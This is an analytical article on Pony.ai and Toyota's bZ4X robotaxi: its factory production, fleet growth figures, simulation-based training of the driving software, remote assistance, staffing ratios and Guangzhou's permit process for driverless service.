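Shen reports that Peng declined to give exact prices at the launch but said the new robotaxis cost 20% to 30% less than Waymo's. Shen puts the cost of producing a Waymo car at between $100,000 and $200,000. On these figures, a Pony.ai robotaxi would cost between $70,000 and $160,000, including the base car, though that range is too wide to be useful.

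A firm price for the kit's parts would still leave out some of the cost of making the bZ4X driverless. Fitting and calibrating the sensors costs extra, and the backup brakes and steering, which are part of the base car, probably do too. Pony.ai's forecast of less than RMB 230,000 for a complete robotaxi in 2027 includes the base car but doesn't separate the car's price from the kit's.

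## The production line and the growth of the fleet

Technicians made Pony.ai's earlier Toyota robotaxis by adding sensors, computers and wiring to finished Lexus and Sienna vehicles. According to 陈, the partners instead designed the bZ4X for Level 4 driving from the first specification, so that workers could install the driving kit while they built the car.

### Fitting the kit in the factory

Converting a finished car into a robotaxi undoes some of the carmaker's work. Technicians may have to remove trim, drill holes in a sealed roof, which can then leak, and draw power from a supply sized for an ordinary car. Two technicians may route the same cable differently, which makes later faults harder to trace. In a factory, workers can install the extra wiring before the trim, the roof can arrive with its mounting points already in place, and each car should match the next.

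Factory installation also affects who can own the cars. Huxiu argues that it makes the driving system an asset that a company can deliver with the car, depreciate and sell to a third party. An investor would probably find a hand-converted car harder to value or insure.

The drawback of factory production is that the carmaker has to settle the design early, while a conversion workshop can start with any car on sale and change a bracket the following week. A factory also needs volume to recover its fixed costs. Suppose the special tools and engineering for a robotaxi line cost RMB 50 million (an invented figure). That adds RMB 50,000 to the cost of each car if the factory builds 1,000, but RMB 5,000 if it builds 10,000.

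Conversion can also work on a fairly large scale. Waymo put well over 1,000 robotaxis on American roads by fitting its equipment to finished Jaguars, later at a dedicated plant in Arizona. The planned bZ4X fleet is therefore not too large to build by conversion, though installing the equipment at the factory should make the cars cheaper and more uniform.

Toyota's approach isn't unusual in China. Huxiu describes the BAIC and GAC models as factory-fitted too. XPeng also builds a robotaxi in Guangzhou, and The Next Web's *XPeng starts its robotaxi line in Guangzhou* describes the first car as the start of a slow increase in production.

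### From painted body to finished robotaxi

GAC Toyota and Pony.ai jointly developed the production line for the bZ4X robotaxi, Monika reported in February. It is GAC Toyota's fifth production line. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026) calls it the "fifth plant", but this is probably a translation error, since 陈 uses the Chinese term for a production line. Pony.ai wrote in *Pony.ai and Toyota Advance Robotaxi Commercialization with Mass-Produced bZ4X Robotaxis* that the line has its own systems for managing production, quality and safety. The announcement doesn't describe the stations where workers fit the kit or the tests a car must pass before it leaves.

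GAC Toyota's process probably resembles general practice, though the order of the steps may differ. Workers typically lay the wiring in the painted body, along with the second power supply and the extra data links. They then install the computer and its cooling, and bolt the sensors to brackets that hold them at fixed angles. Scanners record the serial number of each safety-critical part, so that the company can find every affected car if a batch proves faulty.

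The sensors then need calibration, because the software relies on the exact position and direction of each one. Technicians usually park the car in a marked position facing boards with known patterns. The computer compares what each sensor detects with the boards' actual positions and stores a correction. If a lidar points half a degree to the left of the direction recorded in the software, an object 100 metres away appears about 87 centimetres from its true position, or a quarter of a lane.

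The sensors' clocks must also be synchronised. At 60 km/h a car travels 83 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, so a camera image and a lidar scan taken that long apart would not line up.

Technicians load the driving software before or after calibration, depending on the factory. They check that every controller has the approved version and that the versions work together. Each car also gets its own security keys, so it accepts updates only from the company. Technicians can load the city map later.

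A robotaxi then needs the usual end-of-line checks of brakes, lights and water sealing, as well as tests of its backup systems. A technician might disconnect the main brake controller to see whether the second one takes over in time. A short drive on a test track can reveal a loose sensor that passed calibration while the car was stationary.

After leaving the factory, the bZ4X robotaxis are tested on public roads. The model had a permit for these tests in Guangzhou by 24 April, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*.

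### What the Toyota Production System can check

The Toyota Production System is the way of running a factory that Toyota developed in the decades after the Second World War. One of its two main ideas is to make and deliver parts only when the next step needs them, which avoids large stocks and exposes problems sooner. The other is to stop as soon as something goes wrong. A worker who finds a bolt that won't tighten pulls a cord to call for help, and if the team can't fix the problem within a set time, the line stops. The team then looks for the cause so the fault doesn't recur.

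Both ideas depend on standard work, in which everyone does a task in the same order and the same way. Toyota also designs tools and parts that make mistakes difficult, such as a plug that fits only the right socket.

These methods can catch many of the mistakes workers might make when building a robotaxi, such as a loose connector, a missing seal, a calibration outside its limits or the wrong software version. Such faults could be dangerous in a car with no driver to notice a strange noise or a warning light.

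A factory check compares the car with its design, so it can't show that the design is right. If the software misjudges a cyclist who is about to swerve, uniform production repeats that error in all 1,000 cars, however well they are built. Finding such errors takes simulation and driving on real roads. A factory check also can't prevent a kerb or a car wash from knocking a sensor out of alignment later.

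Toyota's methods and automotive-grade parts may make the robotaxi's doors and suspension as reliable as those of a traditional car, but a traditional car has no part that determines when to turn across oncoming traffic. Gasgoo therefore overstated the case in February when it wrote that these methods and parts gave "an assurance of reliability for Robotaxis comparable to that of traditional vehicles".

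Low volume also weakens the system, because the system improves through repetition. If one car in 500 has a particular fault, a line that finishes a car a minute will produce an example about every eight hours. At the planned rate for the bZ4X, the same fault would appear about once every five months.

### Three cars a day

That planned rate is about three cars a day over the 325 days that remained in 2026 after the first car came off the line on 9 February, or between four and five per working day.

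A busy assembly line typically finishes about one car a minute, so the 1,000 cars planned for the year would take less than 17 hours. GAC Toyota's fifth line may be slower, but even at one car every three minutes it would need only 50 hours, or about a week of normal production at most.

A full-sized line just for the robotaxi would make little sense, although Gasgoo described a "dedicated" one. More likely, GAC Toyota either builds the robotaxi's body alongside ordinary cars and fits the self-driving kit in a separate area, or runs a small, slow dedicated line.

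"Mass production" is therefore a generous term for this volume, though three cars a day is still a lot for a robotaxi. At that rate, the partners could have built the 270 cars in Pony.ai's late-2024 fleet in about three months.

### From 270 robotaxis to 2,768

The totals Pony.ai has published since then show how fast the whole fleet grew. The daily averages below are net of any retired cars, and those based on a "more than" figure are rough.

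| Date | Robotaxis in the fleet | Average daily increase since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 270 | – |
| Late October 2025 | 726 | 1.5 |
| 23 November 2025 | 961 | 7 to 10 |
| 24 April 2026 | More than 1,400 | 3 |
| 26 May 2026 | More than 1,700 | 9 |
| 30 June 2026 | 1,975 | 8 |
| 30 September 2026 | 2,768 | 8.6 |
| 31 December 2026 (target) | 3,500 | 8 needed |

The October figure comes from Caixin, and the other totals come from Pony.ai's announcements and results. In the autumn of 2025, before the Toyota line had produced any cars, the fleet was already growing by at least seven cars a day. BAIC and GAC could therefore supply cars at roughly the mid-2026 pace without Toyota, so the later growth is weak evidence of how many bZ4X robotaxis GAC Toyota built.

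Pony.ai needed 732 more cars in the last three months of 2026 to reach its target of 3,500, or about eight a day. It had added 793 in the previous three months. Adding that many again would bring the fleet to 3,561 by the end of the year, so the target looks achievable, but a delay of little more than a week could make the company miss it. Pony.ai also has a fairly good record on such targets. It had aimed for 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025, and in November of that year Pandaily's *Pony.ai Q3 2025* (2025) reported that it would reach that number early.

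### Why the target rose

On 26 May 2026, Pony.ai raised its fleet target from 3,000 vehicles to more than 3,500, and its forecast for 2026 robotaxi revenue from 3 times the 2025 level to more than 3.5 times. *PONY AI Inc. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026), which announced both changes, also reported that average weekly paid orders were 119% higher in May than in January.

Strong results probably made the higher target easier to announce. Revenue for the quarter was $34.3 million, compared with the average analyst forecast of $21.7 million, according to TTNews, a transport news site. Supply must have mattered too. *Pony.ai Reports Record Quarterly Robotaxi Revenue* (2026) put the fleet at more than 1,700 by then, so the old target required fewer than six new cars a day for the rest of the year, well below the recent pace. The new target required about 1,800 more cars in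 seven months, as The Next Web's *Pony AI raises year-end fleet goal to 3,500 robotaxis* (2026) noted, which is just over eight a day.

The wording has since softened slightly. Pony.ai still wrote "more than 3,500" in August, but by November the target was simply 3,500.

### Which cars Pony.ai counts

Pony.ai called its 1,975 cars a "global" fleet in *PONY AI Inc. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026), so the total includes cars outside China, but it didn't say how many of them were abroad. By the autumn the company was carrying invited passengers without a driver in Zagreb and testing on roads in Manchester.

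The total probably includes some cars that other companies own. Under Pony.ai's joint deployment model, partners buy the robotaxis and Pony.ai earns money from vehicle sales, licences and services. Caixin's *Pony AI’s Robotaxi Revenue Jumps as Asset-Light Push Gains Traction* (2026) attributed the second quarter's revenue growth partly to the shift to this model.

Pony.ai's spending is weak evidence in the same direction. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter was RMB 118.7 million, according to *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, or at most about RMB 150,000 for each of the 793 cars it added. Pony.ai expects a complete robotaxi to cost a little less than RMB 230,000 in 2027, and the 2026 cars presumably cost more, so someone else may have paid for some of them. But Pony.ai may also have paid for some of the cars in a different quarter, and its capital expenditure was nearly twice as high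 in the second quarter.

The total doesn't include the 4,000 or more robotaxis that Pony.ai hopes to deploy abroad with partners. 杨 (2026) wrote in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* that Uber and other partners had committed to these. Pony.ai, however, described Uber's share of more than 2,000 as contracted but the full 4,000 as under agreements "in negotiation".

It is unclear whether Pony.ai's fleet count includes cars that are still in testing or waiting for a permit. The fleet grew by eight or nine cars a day from late April to the end of September, in a year when China tightened its self-driving rules and reportedly froze new permits. Pony.ai could have kept growing by using permits it already held, sending cars abroad or counting cars that couldn't yet carry passengers. In November, it reported adding newly permitted driverless cars to its Shanghai service, so some approvals did come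 through.

Robotaxi revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, while the fleet grew by 40%, which suggests that not many of the new cars were idle. This is only modest evidence, because robotaxi revenue includes sales of cars to partners, and Pony.ai can earn that money before a car has carried any passengers.

### How many are Toyotas?

Pony.ai's results for the second and third quarters give the size of the whole fleet but no separate number for the bZ4X. The fleet's growth doesn't show how many bZ4Xs were added, because any of the three Gen-7 models could account for it. It also doesn't show how many were built, because a bZ4X could have left the factory without joining the fleet.

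Measuring progress towards the plan for 1,000 bZ4X robotaxis requires knowing how many GAC Toyota has built, how many have permits, and how many carry passengers. These numbers could differ widely. In a hypothetical case, the factory might have built 600 by November, of which 400 had test permits and only 100 were open to the public.

Public descriptions of the service could fit a fleet of a few dozen cars or of several hundred. In August Pony.ai wrote that the Toyota model was in "daily service". Gasgoo called the November launch the start of "pilot operations". Two days after the launch, Pony.ai listed the Toyota among the models in fully driverless commercial operation.

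Monika reported in November that Pony.ai and Toyota were operating robotaxis in all four Tier 1 cities. Their robotaxis also include older models such as the Sienna, so the public may not be able to ride in a bZ4X in every one of these cities.

### Rival fleets

Pony.ai has one of the largest robotaxi fleets in China. In August, Bamboo Works (2026) named Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, as the three leaders and singled out Pony.ai for its rapid expansion.

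WeRide had more than 1,800 robotaxis on 31 July 2026, according to Huxiu. Pony.ai probably had about 2,240 on that date, if its fleet grew steadily between June and September. That would be about 400 more than WeRide, but Huxiu warns that the companies don't all count their fleets the same way. A few hundred cars in testing or with partners could account for most of the difference.

Huxiu reports that Apollo Go was in 30 cities in October. Pony.ai aims to be in 20 by the end of the year. Apollo Go's wider reach doesn't mean its fleet is larger, because a company can enter a city with ten cars or a thousand.

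Waymo had about 2,500 robotaxis in November 2025, when Pony.ai had 961. Waymo's figure is now a year old, and Pony.ai's fleet has almost tripled since, so these counts don't establish which fleet is larger today. Tesla is even harder to rank because its total depends on whether to count its early robotaxis, which carried an employee to supervise. Those cars were Model Ys, which Tesla already built in huge numbers for private buyers, so factory output was never the main limit on its fleet.

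Passengers probably care more about how many cars are near them than about a company's total. Pony.ai's targets of 3,500 robotaxis and 20 cities imply an average of 175 cars per city, though most of the cars are surely in the Tier 1 cities. A rival with half as many robotaxis, all in one city, could offer shorter waits there than Pony.ai does.

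## How the software drives and when people help

When a passenger books a robotaxi, Pony.ai's dispatch software picks a nearby car and sends it to a set pick-up point. Shenzhen had more than 10,000 pick-up and drop-off points by November 2025, according to Pony.ai's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025). Passengers can also tap a button in the app to move a waiting car to a handier spot.

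After that, the software has to do all the steering, accelerating and braking. An unprotected left turn is one of the harder parts of an ordinary ride. Traffic in China drives on the right, so the taxi has to cross the oncoming lanes, and with no green arrow to stop the other cars, it must find a gap. In *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Lou uses this turn to explain that driving takes more than recognising objects, because other road users react once the car begins to move.

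### An unprotected left turn

As the taxi approaches a junction, it must work out which lane it is in and where the stop line is. Satellite positioning can be several metres out between tall buildings, so self-driving cars usually match what their sensors detect against a stored map. Cheng reports in *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving* that Pony.ai plans to keep using lightweight maps, although developers of driver assistance are moving away from maps. Peng argues that people also find familiar roads easier to drive.

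The software also has to detect the road users that matter, which in this example are an oncoming car 60 metres away, a cyclist beside it, and a pedestrian waiting to cross the street that the taxi is turning into. The software estimates each one's position, speed and direction.

Then the software has to predict what other road users will do, because sensors can measure a car's speed but not what its driver plans to do. Suppose the taxi needs 4.5 seconds to clear the oncoming lanes. At a steady 50 km/h, the oncoming car would reach the crossing point in 4.3 seconds and hit the taxi. If its driver brakes gently from the start, at 1 metre per second squared, the car is still about 8 metres away when the taxi clears. If the driver speeds up at the same rate, the car arrives in 3.8 seconds.

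The taxi can turn immediately, wait for a longer gap, or edge forward to see whether the other driver yields. Here it shouldn't turn immediately, because it could complete the turn only if somebody else braked. It also has to allow for the pedestrian, because if it gets past the oncoming car and then stops at the crossing, it may end up in front of the cyclist.

Once the software has a path, it converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration. It repeats the whole process many times a second, so the taxi can still stop if the oncoming car speeds up before the taxi has entered that car's lane.

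The software may not have a separate program for each of those steps. In *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, Pony.ai writes that its system maps sensor data directly to driving actions. Peng told Cheng that it combines several smaller models instead of using one very large one. Both accounts could be true, for example if engineers train small linked models together, but neither explains how the parts connect.

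Pony.ai doesn't use a language model to turn sensor data into driving decisions, because describing a scene in words takes time and loses detail. On the November 2025 call, Lou added that such models sometimes produce false information and can learn bad habits from human drivers. Pony.ai does use them for coding and for analysing passengers' feedback.

### How PonyWorld trains the software

Pony.ai trains its driving software in simulated traffic it calls PonyWorld, which it has developed since 2020. The company also uses the name for the whole training system, up to installing finished models in cars.

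Training has two stages. The first, pre-training, uses driving data to teach the model basic skills. In the simplest form of pre-training, the model receives a recorded scene, such as the approach to a left turn, and predicts what the driver did. The training program then adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the recording. Over many recordings, the model learns to stay in its lane, stop at red lights and turn when most drivers would.

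The second stage is reinforcement learning. The simulated taxi attempts the turn repeatedly, sometimes going early and sometimes waiting, while the simulated traffic reacts. Each attempt gets a score, and the training program makes the actions that led to high scores more likely in similar situations. Engineers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

A simple score could combine progress, comfort and safety like this:

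*score = −(seconds of delay) − 2 × (number of hard stops) − K × (chance of a collision)*

This formula is illustrative, and Pony.ai's is certainly more complicated. K sets how heavily a collision counts. Suppose going now causes one hard stop and no delay, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, while waiting adds a 10-second delay and cuts that chance to 1 in a million. If K is 1,000, going scores −3 and waiting about −10, so training favours going, the more dangerous choice. If K is a million, going scores −1,002 and waiting −11, so training favours waiting. In the same traffic, the preference flips when K is about 8,000.

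Pony.ai says its score comes from a second AI model, which it calls an evaluator, rather than from a hand-written formula. The evaluator learns what good driving looks like from the outcomes of real and simulated trips. Lou writes that the score has to balance safety, efficiency, comfort and coordination with other road users. A learned score can handle situations that rule writers didn't anticipate, but it is harder to inspect. Engineers can't look up a value like K, as they could in a formula, and have to test the evaluator in thousands of situations to find out what it rewards.

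Training by trial and error is slow when collisions are rare. If each turn has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the simulated taxi may turn hundreds of times before it crashes once. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the training program directly calculates how a small change, such as setting off half a second later, would alter the result. Pony.ai says this makes training about ten times as efficient, but it recommends the method mainly for common, well-structured situations and still relies on trial and error for complex ones that are hard to model. The method therefore probably helps least in the complex situations that make driverless cars difficult to develop.

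In November 2025, Lou said PonyWorld was generating 10 billion kilometres of simulated test driving a week, and that more than 99% of it involved interaction with other road users. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis in September 2026. If each drove 200 kilometres a day, the fleet would need about 50 years to cover 10 billion kilometres.

Pony.ai has published the principles of this training and a few totals, but not the numbers outsiders would need to judge it, such as how the evaluator weighs a small risk against a long delay or how often simulated drivers behave like real ones in the same situation.

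### Can simulation go beyond human driving?

In *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, its third-quarter results, Pony.ai claims that only reinforcement learning can take its software past the limits of human driving data and solve rare safety problems. There is a good case for the first part of this claim, because recordings of people driving contain few near misses and hardly any crashes, and they can't show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. They also contain plenty of impatient and inattentive driving, which a model that only imitates will copy.

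Simulation lets the software practise rare situations often. If a certain kind of near miss happens once in 5 million kilometres, the same fleet would meet it about once every nine days with each car driving 200 kilometres a day. Pony.ai can reconstruct one such event at a junction and produce hundreds or thousands of versions by changing the positions and movements of the people involved. It also generates scenes its cars have seldom or never met, such as extreme weather, partly from internet data. The software can crash repeatedly in simulation without hurting anyone and learn which earlier action would have prevented each crash.

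Pony.ai says that once its software drives better than people, learning from them is like a top Go player studying amateur games. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Go programs surpassed people by playing against themselves in a perfect simulation, which Go's short, exact rules made possible. No exact rule predicts whether a van driver in Guangzhou will yield, so PonyWorld has to estimate this from observations, and any errors carry over into the policy.

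Suppose 5% of oncoming drivers in simulation refuse to slow down for a turning taxi, but 20% refuse on real roads. A taxi trained in that simulation will pull out into gaps that look safe and meet a driver who won't slow down four times as often as it did in training. If simulated drivers are too aggressive instead, the taxi learns to wait at the junction while a queue builds behind it.

Lou said in August 2026 that local drivers in Zagreb almost never slowed down when they had right of way, even near blind spots (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He said PonyWorld detected this difference automatically, and a few engineers trained a new version of Pony.ai's software to suit. Nine months earlier, he had said that new districts of Shanghai and Shenzhen needed no extra training. Expanding within a city seems to be much easier than entering another country.

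More simulated driving doesn't fix an inaccurate simulation. If the simulated drivers are too polite, ten billion kilometres among them only makes the policy better suited to polite drivers. Pony.ai warns in *The Evolution of Pony.ai’s World Model* that training in an inaccurate simulation can produce wrong behaviour and even do worse than imitating people. Lou writes in his essay that without a way to test the simulation against reality, "more simulation may only amplify hidden errors".

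A badly designed score can cause similar problems even in a perfect simulation. If it penalises only the taxi's own collisions, a policy could score well by cutting in front of an oncoming car that then brakes hard and gets hit from behind. If it penalises risk but not delay, a policy could score best by never turning. A learned evaluator may have flaws that are harder to predict, and reinforcement learning tends to find them because it searches for whatever scores highest.

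To make failures easier to diagnose, Pony.ai has its newer models produce a structured statement of intent with each action during training. One such statement might be that the car is slowing because a pedestrian seems about to cross. Lou lists four possible causes that engineers can check when something goes wrong. If the taxi cuts off a cyclist on a left turn, it may have missed the cyclist, seen the cyclist but chosen to go anyway, chosen to wait but braked too late, or expected the cyclist to slow down. The last is a fault in the simulation, and more training in that simulation would make it worse.

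PonyWorld 2.0, which Pony.ai announced in April 2026, automates part of this work. It compares stated intentions with outcomes, looks for weak spots and identifies what staff should record next, such as certain junctions in low afternoon sun. This is a sensible way to direct effort, but it depends on the stated intention matching what caused the action, and Pony.ai hasn't published a test of that. A fault that affects both the driving and the diagnosis could also go unnoticed.

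Pony.ai has changed its account of how much it needs real-world driving. In November 2025 Lou said that once the simulation matured, the company would no longer use human feedback and real-world data for further improvement. *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, published later, describes real driving by driverless cars as essential, because people react differently to them than to human drivers. The later account is more convincing, and evidence from Zagreb supports it.

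Reinforcement learning can produce driving that no person recorded, but simulation alone can't show whether that driving is better than a person's. OpenDriveLab, which has built a similar loop of finding failures, varying them and retraining, also considers it a central problem to ensure that a model trained on synthetic scenes performs better on real roads.

### What happens at a blocked road

Suppose the taxi completes its left turn and police have closed the lane ahead. Cones block it, and an officer is waving traffic through on the wrong side of the road. The software detects that its path is blocked, slows the taxi and searches for another route. If the taxi can turn off before the cones, it needs no human help.

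If following an officer's directions means crossing a line that the car would normally stay behind, the car can ask a remote assistant, a Pony.ai employee, for advice. The assistant would presumably look at the car's camera images and suggest what to do, such as by confirming that the car may pass to the left of the traffic cones.

The car still does the driving. Its software checks the assistant's suggestion against what the sensors detect, waits for a gap and drives around the obstacle. If a motorcycle appears in that gap, the car should stay where it is, whatever the assistant advised. If it finds no safe way through, it should enter a minimal risk condition, ideally by pulling over. A ground crew may then have to collect it. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's James Peng* (2026) lists rapid response by ground crews among the company's safeguards.

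In remote driving, by contrast, a person far away steers and brakes over a video link. If the picture and the command take 0.3 seconds in total, a car at 30 km/h travels 2.5 metres before it responds to anything the person sees, and if the link drops, nobody is driving. Lou says Pony.ai's assistants never control the steering wheel or pedals and respond only when a car sends a request for help.

He also says the car never waits for a remote command before it acts, so its safety doesn't depend on network speed. That is plausible if "acts" includes stopping. But a car that has asked for help getting past the cones may not move until it gets an answer, so a slow network or a busy assistant can still leave a passenger stuck and a lane blocked.

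Remote assistance also has risks. If the assistant mistakenly confirms that the opposite lane is closed to oncoming traffic, the car may enter it with too little caution. Its sensors may detect an approaching lorry in time, but not one still hidden round a bend.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car is safe only if other drivers can avoid it. A driver at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 75 metres to stop. On an expressway, a bend or a tall lorry can hide a stopped taxi until the next driver is closer than that.

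The left turn is also awkward because the taxi cannot always stop safely when something fails. Stopping before it enters the oncoming lanes delays the cars behind, but stopping two seconds later leaves it broadside to traffic. If a fault occurs then, the taxi needs to clear the junction before stopping, which requires working sensors, steering and software. Pony.ai runs its backup driving system on one of the computer's four chips, so a quarter of the computer's peak capacity has to be enough to get out of the junction.

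Stopping can also endanger people far from the taxi, for example by delaying an ambulance. A passenger who gets out in a lane with moving traffic is in more danger than one who stays inside, so the instructions on the screen or from a remote employee also affect safety.

A count of safe stops would be a poor measure of the software, because a very cautious car could enter a minimal risk condition ten times a day without hitting anything and still be a hazard to traffic. A more useful record would give the number of stops per 1,000 kilometres, where they happened and how long each car stayed there. Pony.ai's descriptions of the system don't include such a record.

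### Three people for 100 cars

Pony.ai needs fewer support staff when fewer cars get stuck. Huxiu reported in November 2026 that, according to Lou, running 100 robotaxis each day takes only three people. It added that Pony.ai hasn't fully explained whether the three include remote assistants, engineers or head-office staff.

The three people per 100 robotaxis can't include all the engineers. At that ratio, the 2,768 robotaxis in the September fleet would need 83 people. Pony.ai had 745 people in research and development at the end of 2025, and another 255 in technical deployment and production. Some of them work on trucks, but 83 is only about 8% of the two groups combined. Lou said in August that entering a new city used to take dozens of engineers and now takes a few people. The daily figure probably leaves out that saving in engineering.

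A year earlier, Pony.ai expected one remote assistant to cover 30 cars by the end of 2025, or about 3.3 assistants per 100 cars. That is close to the newer figure of three people per 100, so the three may be only remote assistants, not the staff who charge, clean or rescue the cars. If the three do include ground staff, Pony.ai's staffing ratio has improved a great deal in a year. Lou said in August that the ratios for both remote assistants and ground staff had "improved significantly", but he gave no figures.

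The amount of work suggests a narrow definition. Three people working eight hours each have 24 hours between them, or a little over 14 minutes a day for each of 100 cars. That would have to cover remote help, cleaning, charging, minor repairs and trips to stranded cars. Some of this takes less labour than it used to. Pony.ai's cars can drive themselves to a free charging bay in an ordinary car park, though somebody may still have to plug them in. Fourteen minutes might be enough on a good day, but it leaves little time for problems such as cleaning up after a sick passenger.

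"Three people" could also mean three on duty at any time. Pony.ai says its service runs around the clock, and filling one post for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. Three posts would then need about 13 employees, plus cover for holidays and sick leave.

Pony.ai had 481 operations staff at the end of 2025, or roughly one for every two robotaxis if the fleet was still close to November's 961. The comparison with a ratio of three per 100 isn't exact, because these employees probably also supported trucks and test cars, but it shows that the lower ratio can leave out much of the work.

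Other companies' employees may do some of this work. Where a partner owns the cars and looks after them locally, Pony.ai needs fewer staff of its own, but the partner needs more. Pony.ai also plans to use the same remote assistants and ground crews for its light trucks, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*, so the figure will depend on how the company divides their time between robotaxis and trucks.

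Peng told Cheng that the number of staff per vehicle won't rise much as the fleet grows. At a steady three staff per 100 cars, expanding from 1,000 cars to 3,500 would still increase the team from 30 people to 105. For the ratio to fall, cars would have to need help less often or staff would have to handle each request faster.

Letting cars wait longer also reduces the number of assistants needed, but it is a worse way to do so. One assistant for 30 cars can give each car an average of two minutes an hour, which may be enough on a quiet afternoon. But requests come in clusters, because a rainstorm or a closed road affects many cars at once. If ten cars reach the same closure together and each request takes a minute, three assistants need about four minutes to answer them all, and the last cars in the queue block the road for most of that time.

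## The permits needed before the cars can carry passengers

Even after passing every factory check, a robotaxi needs permission to drive itself on Chinese streets. China's road traffic law is written for cars with human drivers. A revision with a chapter on self-driving cars had its first reading in the national legislature in August 2026 but is still a draft, according to Newly Possible's legal guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guide, which was compiled with several language models, warns readers to check the official texts. Until the revision passes, companies depend mainly on permissions from individual cities, many of which base their rules on a national trial framework from 2021.

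### From road tests to paid rides

Chinese cities generally distinguish between testing a car, carrying people in it as a trial ("demonstration application"), and running it as a transport business ("demonstration operation"). 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), draft rules from Xiamen's industry bureau, defines the last two as pilots on designated roads, but only demonstration operation covers commercial transport.

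In Guangzhou, a driverless car needs permits for remote testing and for passenger testing, and then a place in the city's commercial pilot programme, according to GDToday's *'Fully driverless' taxis start operation in Nansha, Guangzhou* (2024). Remote testing most likely means the safety supervisor watches from outside the car. The car must also meet requirements for distance driven, emergency response and backup systems, but GDToday doesn't give the thresholds.

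| Stage in Guangzhou | What it allows | Who grants it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road testing | Self-driving on approved roads, with a supervisor in the car | City authorities | Individual cars |
| Remote testing | Self-driving with nobody at the wheel | Probably the same authorities | Probably individual cars |
| Passenger testing | Trial rides | City authorities | Individual cars |
| Commercial pilot | Paid rides, with or without a supervisor in the car | Probably Nansha district together with the city | A company and a model, within a district |

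According to the city government's gazette, Guangzhou's transport, industry and police bureaus jointly issued the city's guidance on road tests in 2020. Under Xiamen's draft, the industry bureau coordinates the work, the transport bureau oversees commercial service, and the traffic police issue temporary number plates and deal with crashes. Guangzhou probably divides the work similarly.

The stages don't have to follow the exact order in the table. Pony.ai got a taxi licence in 2022 and began running self-driving taxis in Nansha, Guangzhou's southernmost district, with a supervisor in each car. It removed the supervisors from some cars there in January 2024, when it was the only company in the district's driverless pilot.

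A city can allow fewer cars to carry passengers than it licenses for testing. In an early count, Gasgoo's *Guangzhou greenlights autonomous vehicles for pilot operation* reported that Guangzhou had licensed 201 cars from 11 companies for testing but let only 121 of them carry passengers. The cars could use 202 roads in six districts. Nansha planned to admit no more than 2,000 self-driving vehicles by 2025, in four stages.

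A new model needs its own approval for paid service, even if the company already runs a paid service with another model. Gabriella reported in *Pony.ai’s Sienna-based Robotaxi approved for paid services in Guangzhou* that the Toyota minivan received a separate approval for Nansha. So the bZ4X couldn't use the Aion V's permissions, although both use the Gen-7 driving system.

### How much testing cities ask for

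Jiangmen, a smaller city south-west of Guangzhou, publishes how much driving it requires at each stage. A car there generally needs 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of self-driving tests on the proposed routes before it can carry people or goods in a trial, and the same amount of trial service before it can join a paid pilot. At 200 kilometres a day, each stage would take five days.

Jiangmen requires much more of the company. An applicant for a paid pilot must have at least 20 cars licensed or registered in China, and must have completed at least 200,000 kilometres of road tests and 100,000 kilometres of trial service. For taxis, it must also have carried at least 10,000 passengers. Twenty cars each driving 200 kilometres a day could cover the combined 300,000 kilometres in 75 days. Pony.ai had driven more than 45 million kilometres in tests worldwide by mid-2025, according to AAP's *Pony.ai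 Accelerates Gen-7 Robotaxi Deployment with Road Testing Launch in China's Guangdong*.

If Guangzhou's thresholds are similar, the required driving would take up only a small part of the time the bZ4X spent in testing. Pony.ai and Toyota may have tested the car for much longer than the minimum, and officials also need time to review applications.

A permit may also depend on the car's software. Shanghai's rules, in force since 30 October 2026, require companies to get approval before making a major software change to a car in a test or demonstration. This could slow Pony.ai, which regularly retrains its driving model, although Shanghai has a simpler process for some smaller updates.

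### The bZ4X's path to service

The first production bZ4X robotaxi left the factory on 9 February 2026. Pony.ai announced on 24 April that the model had a permit for road tests in Guangzhou, but *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* doesn't give the permit's date or say whether it required a person at the wheel. The public service opened on 16 November, nearly seven months after the announcement.

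Pony.ai and Toyota haven't published dates for the stages in between. If the service was fully driverless from its first day, the bZ4X must have received permission to drive without a supervisor and to carry passengers by 16 November. Trial rides may have begun by August, when Pony.ai described the model as in service.

The bZ4X took longer to reach paid driverless service than GAC's Gen-7 car. Pony.ai announced road tests of the GAC car in Guangdong in June 2025 and began paid driverless service with it about five months later. The bZ4X took nearly seven months from the announcement of its permit, which may have been issued earlier.

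### What opened on 16 November

The service began in Nansha, where GAC Toyota is based. Toyota's Chinese arm described it as a "demonstration operation" (示范运营), according to 东方财富网's *丰田与小马智行合作车型铂智4X Robotaxi在广州开启示范运营* (2026), while Pony.ai called it a fully driverless commercial service. Both can be right, since a demonstration operation is a commercial service run as a pilot. But 陈 cautions that putting a production model into demonstration operation isn't the same as large-scale commercialisation.

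*Pony.ai und Toyota starten bZ4X-Robotaxi in Guangzhou* (Schock, 2026) and *Pony.ai и Toyota запустили беспилотное такси в Гуанчжоу* (Савихина, 2026) report that passengers can book the car at any hour. Schock wrote the first article with AI tools, based on a report by the car site CnEVPost, and notes that the launch coverage relies mainly on the companies' own account.

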